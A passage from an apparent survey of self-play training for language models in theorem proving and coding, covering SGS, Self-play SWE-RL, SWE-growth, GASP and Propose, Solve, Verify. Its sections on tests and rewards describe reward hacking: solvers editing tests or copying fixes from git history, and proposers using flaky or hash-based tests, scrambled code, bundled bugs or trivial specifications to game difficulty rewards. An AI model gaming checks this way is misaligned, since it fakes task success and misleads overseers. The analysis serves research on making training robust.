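In 8 million attempts, SGS solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning left unsolved after 4 million. The comparison is biased in favor of SGS, which had twice as many attempts and was tested only on targets the other method had failed to solve. Even a second run of the ordinary method would probably have solved a few of them. But SGS made progress on these targets from the start of its run and kept making it.

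After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, could prove in four attempts at each. This doesn't mean that the small model had become the better prover. By round 200 it had made up to 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, while the large model did no training between its attempts.

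### Which parts mattered

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted asymptote of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted asymptote of 65.5% |
| No Guide, and a proposer that never trains | Worse than both versions above, better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No Guide, and a proposer that never sees the targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

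Showing the proposer the unsolved targets made the largest difference. In the version without a Guide, this accounted for more than 5 of the 7 points. Without the targets in its prompt, the proposer wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help solve more targets, so a difficulty reward and a perfect verifier were not enough.

The frozen proposer ran out of useful problems. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, so fewer were suitable for training, and the method reverted to ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the proposer clearly helped here, whereas it had added little in Absolute Zero. This isn't necessarily evidence against AlphaProof's fixed proposer, which is a different and probably much more capable model than the 7B one in this test.

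Without the Guide, the proposer eventually collapsed. More than 80 percent of its theorems came to have a conclusion that was a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Given a target about the sides of a triangle, the full system still produced a sensible theorem at round 195. That theorem assumed a particular order of the side lengths, which is a natural way to split the original problem into cases. The version without the Guide produced a convoluted list of alternatives.

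Adding "or" clauses is a good way for the proposer to earn a difficulty reward. For example, the statement "for every whole number n, n² + n is even, or n³ = 50, or n is prime" is true because its first clause is always true, and the proposer can add any number of other clauses without making it false. The solver has to find the clause it can prove, which makes the problem harder without adding any mathematics. This probably explains why the version without the Guide gave the solver many more problems it could solve than the full system did. The extra problems didn't help with the targets.

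The Guide clearly kept the proposer's theorems tidy, but it is less certain that it helped the solver much. The two asymptotes differ by 1.6 points. Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across these fits, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both asymptotes are equally uncertain, the standard deviation of their difference is about √2 × 1.1 = 1.6 points, as large as the difference. Refitting a single run also leaves out the variation between runs, which could be larger.

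There is some other evidence for the Guide. The full system was ahead at every point in training, although these points aren't independent, because a solved target stays solved. The collapse came late, at around 4 million attempts, when the version without the Guide had already made much of its progress, so the gap might well widen in a longer run.

Bailey and colleagues also tuned the Guide's instructions by hand. They looked for flaws in the theorems proposed during a long trial run and told the Guide to mark those flaws down. The final instructions penalise long lists of "or" clauses. Their central hypothesis is that a language model can tell whether a smaller problem would help with a larger one, but this experiment can't separate that ability from the researchers' own knowledge of what had gone wrong. A simple program that rejected long conclusions and lists of alternatives might have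 had much of the same effect, but they don't report testing one.

For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver trained on more of the related practice theorems as it got closer to a proof. We would expect this if the practice helped, but also if the solver were getting better at the topic for some other reason. In either case, it would start to solve the simpler theorems and, later, the target.

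Because the Guide is fixed, its standard for a helpful theorem can't change as the solver improves. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the Guide on which theorems came shortly before a target was solved. This would bring the method closer to rewarding the proposer for the solver's improvement. They also expect larger models to write better practice problems, but they tested only one model size.

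### When the solver stops varying

A difficulty reward also depends on how the solver trains. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the solver's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, because it makes successful outputs more likely at the expense of all others. This can lead to entropy collapse, where the solver writes nearly the same thing on every attempt at a given problem, so it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

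The proposer earns nothing in either case, since R_solve is zero when all the attempts fail and when they all succeed. Consider two solvers that both get half of their problems right on average:

| Solver | True chance of success on each problem | Problems with mixed results in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5 on all of them | 99% |
| Collapsed | 0.99 on half, 0.01 on half | 8% |

The proposer can learn something about difficulty from nearly every problem with the varied solver, but with the collapsed one its reward is zero for more than nine problems in ten, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. It then can't find the problems of intermediate difficulty that might have restored some of the solver's variety.

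When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, entropy fell quickly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer failed to learn. SGS then had essentially the same asymptote as CISPO without self-play, so the proposer and Guide had added nothing.

They instead chose REINFORCE½, which makes correct proofs more likely and skips any problem with a solve rate above one half. Skipping these problems probably helps preserve variety, because when the solver rarely fails at a problem, GRPO pushes it hard toward never failing. The solver's entropy still fell when it trained on the targets alone, though more slowly than with CISPO, and it stayed stable when the proposer's problems were added.

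A solver whose attempts are varied lets the proposer find suitable problems, and these problems in turn seem to keep the solver's attempts varied. Bailey and colleagues think this link is key to successful self-play with language models. They don't rule out CISPO, but expect it to need an addition such as an entropy reward or a KL penalty.

### When the set of provable theorems can keep growing

All these systems assume that a solver can get from easy theorems to hard ones in small steps. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which such steps would succeed. It treats theorems as points in a graph and connects two theorems if any solver of the kind being trained has a similar chance of proving either. The proposer moves at random from a theorem to one of its neighbours.

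Let p be the success rate at which a theorem counts as known, and suppose that neighbouring theorems never differ by more than p/2. One round works like this:

1. The solver trains on theorems with known proofs, until it proves all but a small share ε of them with a success rate of at least p.
2. The proposer moves from each of these theorems to a neighbour.
3. If the solver's success rate on the old theorem was at least p, it is at least p/2 on the neighbour. With p = 0.5, for example, the solver has at least a 25 percent chance on each attempt, and 20 attempts will produce a proof more than 99 percent of the time.
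4. The new proofs become training data, which raises the success rate on the new theorems to p, and the next round starts from there.

This lets the solver move outward, but the number of known theorems grows quickly only if the graph keeps opening up. Chen and Li therefore require that a large share of the edges around any finite set of theorems lead out of it. In the simplest case, there has to be a constant κ such that, for every finite set A,

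(total number of edge ends at theorems in A) ≤ κ × (number of edges leaving A)

An endlessly branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition with κ = 3. No fixed κ works for a line, because a stretch of n theorems has 2n edge ends but only two edges leaving it, however large n is. A family of problems that only get bigger, such as products of longer and longer numbers, is like a line. The solver can move along it forever, but the number of problems it can solve grows only by a fixed amount each round.

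If the condition holds, Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of known theorems after t rounds is at least

c × ((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where c is a constant that depends on the starting set. The bound grows exponentially if ε is smaller than 1/(2κ²). For the branching tree, training has to fail on fewer than 5.6 percent of theorems. If it fails on 1 percent, the bound grows by about 10 percent per round.

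The result also assumes a starting set of theorems with known proofs, which is easy to provide, and a proposer that can find a theorem's neighbours in the graph. In practice a language model can write related statements, but some will be false, and the graph contains only true ones.

The analysis depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that success on one theorem carries over to neighbouring theorems. Chen and Li assume this because, as they note, standard learning theory can't justify it when the neighbours lie outside the training data. The second is that the graph keeps branching, but nobody knows whether the graph of real theorems does.

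These two assumptions are also in tension. Two theorems share an edge only if no solver of the relevant kind is good at one and bad at the other. The more flexible the solvers are, the more likely one of them can prove one theorem but not the other, which removes the edge. A powerful type of model could therefore have a graph with few edges. A looser definition of "similar" would add edges but weaken the argument in step 3.

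Chen and Li illustrate the first assumption with problems that ask for the power to which g must be raised to give h. Multiplying h by g produces a new problem whose answer is one higher, so a solver that can handle either problem can use the same trick to handle the other. This is a convincing example of neighbouring theorems, but the problems form a ring, and as on a line, few links lead out of any run of neighbouring problems.

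### Counting theorems or covering ground

Exponential growth in the number of theorems isn't enough either, since they could all be variations on the same idea. Chen and Li cite Minimo's long statements and STP's need for an elegance filter as signs of this problem. They measure diversity by counting every theorem within τ steps of one the solver knows, where τ is a small whole number. If one solver knows six theorems from a single tight cluster and another knows six spread across two clusters, the second has more theorems within one step of what it knows, so its knowledge is more diverse.

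This count would be hard to compute, so they use a property of the training data instead. Take the probabilities with which theorems appear in training, let them spread through the graph for τ random steps, and call the result q. The diversity of the training data is

Div = 1/Σ q(x)²/π(x)

where the sum runs over all theorems x, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long random walk would spend at x. With four theorems and π = 1/4 for each, Div is 0.25 if q is concentrated on one theorem, 0.5 if it is split evenly between two, and 1 if it is spread over all four. High diversity in the training data guarantees a larger minimum number of theorems within reach of a well-trained solver.

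The improved proposer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximise Div, which favours neighbours that lead somewhere new. The effect can be large when theorems form dense clusters. For example, suppose each theorem is linked to all the others in its cluster of 1,000 and to one theorem in each of three other clusters. A random walk then leaves its cluster on only 3 of every 1,002 steps, while the improved proposer leaves on about three in four. The proof covers a special class of very regular graphs, and the paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how much this would help a real system.

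The theory has no target problems. A proposer that maximises diversity explores in every direction, whereas SGS is designed to move toward particular theorems. A set of known theorems can grow exponentially for a long time without including any of those targets. Unlike the proposers in STP and SGS, the one in the theory also doesn't adapt to the current solver.

Chen and Li acknowledge another gap: their proposer always starts from a single theorem. A mathematician who knows that X implies Y and that Y implies Z can conclude that X implies Z, but a proposer that moves from one theorem to the next has no natural way to combine two results. Minimo couldn't build on its earlier theorems at all, and SGS passes on what it learns from a lemma only through the solver's weights.

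## Coding agents that plant bugs and repair them

In theorem proving, a proposer only has to write a statement, because Lean can check any proof of it. Setting a software engineering problem takes much more. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, usually works on a whole repository, meaning all the files in a software project. The proposer needs a working copy of the project and the software it depends on, and has to supply both a task and the tests that decide whether the solver has done it. A fault in any of these can give the solver a misleading reward.

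### Weak, flaky and gamed tests

Weak tests accept wrong programs. In an example from *Propose, Solve, Verify*, the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and the only test checks that it returns "true" for 3. The program `return n == 3` passes.

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed, for example because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose a correct repair has to pass ten independent flaky tests, each of which passes 95 percent of the time. All ten pass only about 60 percent of the time, so the solver gets a penalty for about two in five correct repairs. The measured solve rate also falls, which makes the task look harder than it is. A proposer rewarded for difficulty could therefore increase its reward by choosing flaky tests.

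Solvers can also cheat on tests by editing them or by finding the answer in the project. Most projects use git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of every file, so if a proposer breaks a working program, the correct code is still in the project's history.

### A bug in five files

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* presents a system, Self-play SWE-RL, that was designed with these problems in mind. It starts from ready-made, isolated copies of software projects. The proposer gets no list of tests, no command for running them and no description of any known fault. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, and hands in five files:

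| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `bug_inject.diff` | Changes to the code that create the bug |
| `test_weaken.diff` | Changes to the tests that hide the bug |
| `test_files.txt` | A list of test files to restore before marking |
| `test_script.sh` | Commands that run the tests |
| `test_parser.py` | A program that turns the printed results into a pass or fail for each test |

The second file also serves as the problem statement. The system reverses it to get the changes that restore the original tests, then asks the solver to make the code pass those tests.

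For example, suppose that the project runs an online shop. The file `prices.py` stops discounts from exceeding 100 percent, and `cart.py` refuses orders for items that are out of stock. The proposer removes both safeguards, so two tests fail, and then weakens those tests until they pass again. Before the solver sees the bug, the system checks that:

1. every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list includes all the test files that the proposer weakened;
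2. the parser reliably produces a result for each test;
3. enough tests pass on the original code;
4. the bug changes enough code files;
5. enough of the tests that passed before now fail;
6. weakening the tests makes some of the failing ones pass;
7. every changed code file contributes to the bug.

The paper calls the last check inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program to find out whether its tests notice. Here the system starts from the broken program and restores one file at a time, using the original tests:

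| State of the code | Discount test | Stock test |
|---|---|---|
| Both files broken | Fails | Fails |
| Only `prices.py` restored | Passes | Fails |
| Only `cart.py` restored | Fails | Passes |

Each restored file makes a failing test pass, so the bug is acceptable. If the proposer had also changed `colors.py`, which neither test uses, restoring that file would fix neither test and the system would reject the bug. The proposer therefore can't use irrelevant edits to reach the required number of changed files.

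This check also rejects some good bugs. If every failing test depends on both files being correct, restoring either one alone won't make any test pass, even though both changes contribute to the bug. Faults that interact this way are common in large programs and are probably good practice for a solver.

### Handing the bug to the solver

The system applies the bug and the weakened tests, then deletes the git history and starts a new one from the broken version so that the solver can't look up the original code and copy it. To grade a repair, the system rebuilds the broken project, applies the solver's changes, restores the listed test files to undo any edits the solver made to them, and runs the tests. The solver gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

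The solver still sees the tests in advance, so it could write code that satisfies them without fixing the bug. The paper reports no cases of this but suggests keeping some tests hidden in future.

Failed repairs provide more problems. Suppose the solver restores the stock check but limits discounts to 10 percent instead of 100. The system can save this half-repaired project as a new problem for the solver, called a "higher-order bug". When code is simply removed, the solver mostly learns to write the missing part again, but failed repairs contain the kind of mistakes programmers make while working. The system doesn't create bugs from failed repairs of higher-order bugs, because the new bugs would be more likely to duplicate existing ones.

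### How the proposer could exploit its reward

The proposer earns −1 if a bug fails any of the checks and −0.8 if the solve rate, s, is 0 or 1. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s. With eight attempts, this gives:

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.125 |
| 7 | −0.575 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

If p is the solver's true chance of repairing the bug, the expected reward works out at

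−0.8 + 1.8((1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸)

The part inside the outer brackets is Absolute Zero's expected reward. Multiplying it by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 doesn't move the peak, so the proposer again does best with a solve rate of 26 percent. (The paper gives a rounder figure of about 20 percent.)

The new numbers do change the relative penalty for an invalid proposal. In Self-play SWE-RL, an invalid proposal earns only 0.2 less than a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, while a bug of the best difficulty earns on average 1.17 more than such a bug. In Absolute Zero, these gaps are 1 and 0.65. The proposer in Self-play SWE-RL therefore loses relatively little by attempting a complicated bug that may fail a check.

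An appendix to the paper explains how a very capable proposer could collect the best reward indefinitely without teaching the solver anything. The simplest way is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26 percent of the time. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't prevent this, because the test could pass or fail based on a number calculated from the text of the submitted code. Each repair would then get a fixed but arbitrary result, and an exception for the original code would get the test through the checks. Self-play SWE-RL blocks the most direct version by restoring the project's own test files, but the proposer also writes the script and the parser, and could in principle use the same trick there.

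Even if the proposer couldn't alter any part of the marking, it could make the program fail at random and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find the fault. The solver's best response is then to change nothing. The paper notes that this strategy isn't strictly dominant, because a solver could lower the proposer's reward by making the code worse, but the solver has no incentive to do so.

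A proposer could also bundle several ordinary bugs into one task. If the solver has an 80 percent chance of repairing each bug, it repairs all six bugs in a bundle about 26 percent of the time. Once that chance rises to 95 percent, the proposer needs 26 bugs to keep the same solve rate. As with ever longer multiplications, the proposer never has to find a new kind of problem. Such a bundle can pass all seven checks, because each changed file can make its own test fail.

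A proposer won't necessarily discover these strategies. The paper points out that even a superintelligent one might not if it didn't understand how its training worked. The paper recommends starting from a large variety of real projects, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping before it learns to exploit the game fully.

### What self-play added

The researchers started with a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues checked by people, and by 7.8 points on 731 more complex problems from SWE-Bench Pro.

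They also trained the same model on the same projects in the usual way, with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Self-play stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. This is a strong result because the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the self-play solver had trained only on problems stated as tests. The standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, which is small next to the overall gain but matters more for the differences between training methods.

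The proposer needed detailed instructions. When the prompt only asked it to introduce bugs, it tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver learned least from these. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best version alternated between this instruction and one to undo past changes found in the git history, such as bug fixes, so some of the training bugs were ones that programmers had originally made.

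The researchers also trained a solver only on repairs, using valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs with the duplicates removed. It did worse than a model trained with full self-play. The bugs no longer changed as the solver improved, and the solver also got no practice exploring projects, finding tests and breaking code, so it is unclear which mattered more. Training a model only to plant bugs made it worse at repairing them.

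The difficulty reward contributed almost nothing, since results were nearly as good when the proposer earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. The researchers suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what made a bug hard. Because the proposer and solver share a model, the proposer could still change as the solver improved, even without feedback on difficulty. The difficulty reward's weak influence may also explain why the proposer didn't learn to exploit it.

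Training ran for only 150 steps, on 512 graphics processors. Attempts to scale it further failed because the model began to produce gibberish. The researchers also tried having the proposer describe its bugs in ordinary language, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and converged on the same pattern. Training therefore still lacked the kind of language found in real bug reports.

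### Building bugs from failed repairs

A valid bug may still be useless for training the solver. Before building its main system, *SWE-growth* tested a solver on 63 planted bugs, with four attempts at each. The solver failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so 79 percent of the bugs gave GRPO no learning signal. A separate teacher model with fixed weights repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, which suggested a way to use problems too hard for the solver alone.

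A round of *SWE-growth* goes as follows:

1. The system takes tasks that the solver failed in the previous round and uses its attempts to construct new bugs, which serve as training examples for the proposer (the "Injector").
2. The proposer plants bugs in working projects. The system keeps a bug only if it breaks the intended tests and leaves the other specified tests passing.
3. The solver makes four attempts at each bug. The teacher also makes four, unless the solver has succeeded every time.
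4. If the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs.
5. The solver tries the selected bugs again. Those with mixed results go into reinforcement learning, provided that the teacher's success rate is still higher.
6. The proposer earns 1 for each bug that qualifies for either kind of training. Other valid bugs earn nothing, and invalid ones can cost up to a full point.

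Like PAIRED, this method rewards the proposer for problems that another model solves more reliably than the solver being trained. But the reward is the same for any qualifying gap, and four attempts are too few to measure the gap well. If the teacher and the solver each had a 50 percent chance of repairing a bug, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that the solver repaired it in some attempts but not all, and that the teacher repaired it more often.

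The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, starting from 101 real software issues. They compared it with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL and with simpler uses of the teacher. They also tested it on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks on which none of the models had trained. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
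|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play SWE-RL with teacher's repairs | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| Imitating the teacher, without self-play | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7 | 17.2 |

On SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-growth* was less than a point ahead of plain imitation, which is within the variation between repeated tests. But imitation used more than 6,500 tasks, and its gains didn't carry over to TerminalBench, where *SWE-growth* was clearly ahead. That variation comes from testing the same models three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

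Their version of Self-play SWE-RL gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.8 in the original experiment. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the model, set of projects and amount of computation were different. But it suggests that a small run shouldn't be expected to reproduce the larger gain.

In another experiment, the teacher improved the solver without being better overall, because it could repair some bugs that the solver couldn't. The teacher, a 9-billion-parameter model, solved 192 of 688 benchmark tasks, while the untrained solver solved 195. After one round of training, the solver solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before.

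More source issues helped only with similar tasks. Increasing the number of issues from 101 to 1,000 raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, in runs that continued until performance levelled off. The TerminalBench score fell from 17.5 to 16.1 percent.

### Checking whether bugs are realistic

Tests can confirm that a change broke a program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied a proposer that can make any change to a single Python function. They built a benchmark with four broken versions of each of 127 functions. One had a bug that a person deliberately added to a correct solution, and another was a faulty AI-written solution that a person edited. The other two contained mistakes that a weaker and a stronger language model made when writing the function.

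In ordinary self-play, the proposer learned to write harder bugs and the solver learned to repair them. At first, the solver also got better at repairing the benchmark's bugs. Its performance later declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited, as the proposer's bugs became less realistic.

Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs from the same four sources but different tasks. Some of these replaced the proposer's bugs in the solver's training. The proposer also received a bonus for bugs that resembled the reference bugs. To measure the resemblance, the system turned each code change into a list of numbers and compared it with the closest reference bugs. The bonus for a bug depended on how its similarity compared with the proposer's recent average, and the system limited the bonus so that it wouldn't outweigh the main reward.

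The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired at the first attempt:

| Training | Average | Human bugs | Human-edited AI code | Weaker model's mistakes | Stronger model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| With all four kinds of reference bug | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| With human reference bugs only | 32.0 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

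The untrained model averaged 25.8 percent. The two uses of reference bugs worked much better together than separately. Training the solver on reference bugs without the bonus raised the ordinary self-play average to only 29.5 percent, and the bonus alone raised it to 30.9 percent.

The solver improved by only 1.3 points on human bugs, which is fewer than two of the 127. Most of the gain came from mistakes made by language models. The reference collection contained the same kinds of mistakes as the test, so the solver may have learned more about these particular sources than about realistic bugs in general. The human bugs weren't entirely natural either, since people had planted them on request. Still, the method needs few examples, as Choi and colleagues found that even 50 reference bugs helped.

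### Working toward real programming problems

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) used real problems as distant goals, which they call "goalposts". From 601 programming-contest problems, they selected 146 that a 7B model couldn't solve in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning or Absolute Zero's training.

The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma". It then writes a harder version of the lemma, the "lift", without seeing the goalpost again, so that it can't simply copy the original problem. If p is the solve rate, the two rewards are

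lemma: (4p(1 − p))⁵, for p between 0.3 and 0.7

lift: 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹, for p between 0.1 and 0.5

and −0.5 outside those ranges. These formulas give:

| Solve rate | Reward for a lemma | Reward for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.5 |

The lemma should give the solver a starting point, and the lift should take it a little further. The system also rejects new problems that are almost identical to earlier ones.

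With 20 attempts at each test problem, the model trained with *GASP* solved 33.7 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for Absolute Zero and 33.1 percent for reinforcement learning on the real problems. Combining *GASP* with the real problems gave 34.5 percent. The comparison with Absolute Zero somewhat favors *GASP*, because Jana and colleagues chose the best saved version of their model using the same test, while Absolute Zero's developers used a wider set of benchmarks.

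Three runs together solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, with 100 attempts per problem at each checkpoint tested. No run solved more than six, and the model often failed to solve a problem that it had solved at the previous checkpoint. The models used to select the goalposts solved none of them because Jana and colleagues had removed every problem those models could solve. A new run of ordinary training might have solved a few by luck.

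One example from Jana and colleagues shows how the connection to the goal can weaken. In the goalpost, a person in iron armor walks across a grid and can't move after stepping next to a magnet. The task is to find the starting point from which the person can reach the most cells. The lemma is only to find the largest connected open area in a maze, which leaves out the difficulty caused by the magnets. The lift adds diagonal connections and "additional complex patterns of walls" but doesn't bring that difficulty back. They acknowledge that models often make problems harder by adding constraints, and that their system doesn't check whether a lemma or a lift leads toward its goalpost.

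### Task generation in a larger model

These experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ornith (2026) describes a similar loop in Ornith 1.5, a family of models with up to 397 billion parameters. The model proposes new tasks, attempts them, and generates a scaffold for each one, meaning the tools and procedures that guide its work. Reinforcement learning improves all three together.

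The reward for a new task reportedly multiplies scores for validity, difficulty and novelty, much as Self-Guided Self-Play multiplies difficulty by the Guide's score. The novelty score would discourage the proposer from repeating one kind of task, but it does not measure relevance, which Self-Guided Self-Play does, and a task can be valid, hard and new without being useful.

Ornith's model card compares the largest model with its predecessor, Ornith 1.0, which improved its scaffolds and solutions but didn't generate its own tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose from 77.5 to 86.1 percent, slightly above the 85 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The SWE-bench Pro score rose from 62.2 to 65.1 percent. For the SWE-bench tests, the developers deleted the git history and switched off network access so that the model couldn't look up existing solutions. These results show that task generation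 can be part of training a very capable coding model, but the card doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new tasks.

### Replacing tests with specifications

*Propose, Solve, Verify* avoids weak and flaky tests by having the proposer write formal specifications. A specification states which inputs a program must accept and what has to be true of its output. For a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list, the paper gives two conditions:

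1. No number in the list is larger than the result.
2. The result is itself in the list.

The solver writes the program in Rust, a programming language, along with the statements needed to prove that it works. A program called Verus then checks the proof. If Verus accepts the proof, the function meets both conditions for every possible non-empty list, including any that a test suite would have missed.

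The system begins with a set of existing specifications and repeats these steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checks them.
2. The system labels each specification by its solve rate: "easy" from 80 percent upward, "medium" from 20 percent, "hard" below that, and "impossible" if every attempt failed.
3. A fresh copy of the original solver trains on one verified solution to each solved problem.
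4. The proposer sees three examples with each label and writes new specifications, with a quarter of the requests for each level of difficulty.
5. Verus removes specifications that are not well formed, and the rest join the collection.

The proposer adapts only through the examples in its prompt. Its weights never change, so it can't learn to exploit a reward. The solver learns only from successes. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof, and a method such as GRPO would penalize the solver for writing that program.

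The researchers used a 3B model and 274 initial specifications. They then tested it on specifications for short programming exercises from two other collections. The table gives the percentage solved at the first attempt:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier method, without further training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the initial specifications only | 11.0 | 11.0 |
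| Self-play | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Checking the solutions was essential. The difficulty labels helped less. Removing them lowered the average over all the paper's measures from 43.3 to 40.9 percent. The proposer had only loose control over difficulty, as the solver succeeded on 55 percent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 percent at those meant to be hard. Changing the examples in the prompt each time mattered more than the labels, because it produced about two and a half times as many different problems. Without it, the average fell to 38.7 percent.

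The paper's largest reported improvement, 9.6-fold, comes from a different experiment, in which self-play began with the MBPP test specifications themselves but no human solutions. The model reached 36.8 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for training on those specifications alone. The ratio is so large partly because the baseline did worse than AlphaVerus did without further training.

Several small rounds also worked better than one large one. The model solved 21.0 percent of the initial specifications at the first attempt when the 1,000 new problems came in a single batch, and 42.3 percent when they came in five batches of 200. This supports the basic idea of self-play, that problems are more useful when the proposer can take the solver's latest results into account.

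However, a proof only guarantees that a program meets its specification, and the specification may require almost nothing. If the proposer left out the second condition in the example above, Verus would accept a function that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value its number type allows. Contradictory requirements are even worse. If a specification requires the input list to be both empty and non-empty, no input qualifies, so any program meets it.

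The filter on new specifications is unlikely to catch either problem. It attaches each specification to a placeholder program and turns off Verus's check of that program. The paper calls this a test of logical consistency, but it seems to show little more than that the specification is well-formed.

Solve rates don't help much in identifying trivial specifications, because these look like easy problems, which the system deliberately asks for. The gains on outside exercises show that useful specifications were common enough for the solver to learn, but the paper doesn't measure how many were trivial. A simple extra filter could test each specification with a few useless programs, such as one that ignores its input and returns a fixed value, and flag any specification they satisfy.

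## Where new knowledge comes from in a closed loop

When a model writes its own problems, their content comes from its own weights, except for what a checker, a real code repository or a set of target problems adds. Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve in such a loop.

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random weights, and everything it learned was a consequence of those rules that it found by computation. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, so optimists think only computing power limits self-play in mathematics. *SPICE* argues instead that language models' self-play always plateaus or collapses without an outside source of information, because the proposer and solver share the same knowledge and the problems can't be more varied than the text the model first learned from.

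Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "new". The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Nobody knew those factors until 1903, but they follow from arithmetic, so a closed loop can in principle find them. The height of a particular mountain doesn't follow from any rules. Someone has to measure it, so a closed loop can't find it unless that information is already in the model.

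Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, call facts like the height contingent information. They distinguish it from universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying and recursion that occur in many kinds of data. They accept that contingent information has to come from contact with the world, but explain why computation is valuable even when it adds no facts. A short program can generate everything AlphaZero learned, and brute force could solve Go given unlimited time. Because time is limited, a network that stores the results of a long search is useful.

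Even when outside facts are available, training still has to store them in the model's weights. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can absorb knowledge it lacks, and Absolute Zero's training method failed the test. Supervised training on problems and tests the model wrote itself partly succeeded, scoring 22.5 and 8.7 on the benchmark's two measures, compared with 39.6 and 11.6 for curated problems. *SE-Bench* attributes Absolute Zero's failure to reinforcement learning, which is plausible because a solver that almost never guesses a fact has almost no successful attempts to learn from.

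### Information that a limited learner can use

In Claude Shannon's information theory, a fixed calculation can't increase the information in its input, so by this measure a closed loop never produces anything new. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure ignores the limits of real learners. For example, 2⁶⁷ − 1 already determines its factors, but a solver needs a lot of computation to find them.

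They therefore use a measure called epiplexity, which depends on the learner. Among all models P that fit within a fixed size and computing time, take the one that makes this total smallest:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model's description. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with that model's help. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is whatever still looks random to a learner with those limits. Some examples show how they differ:

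| Data | Learnable structure | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated many times | low | low |
| Coin flips | low | high |
| Output of a good scrambling function | low | high |
| Varied proofs at the learner's level | high | moderate |

A difficulty reward can pay for coin flips and scrambled data, even though both are low in learnable structure.

Liu, Qi and colleagues set three conditions for continued improvement:

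- Proposing and checking must be easier than solving, by a margin the solver can handle, and the proposer and verifier must improve as the solver does.
- The model's size or reasoning time must grow, so that it can absorb more complicated structure.
- The system must look for outside information suited to the solver's current level.

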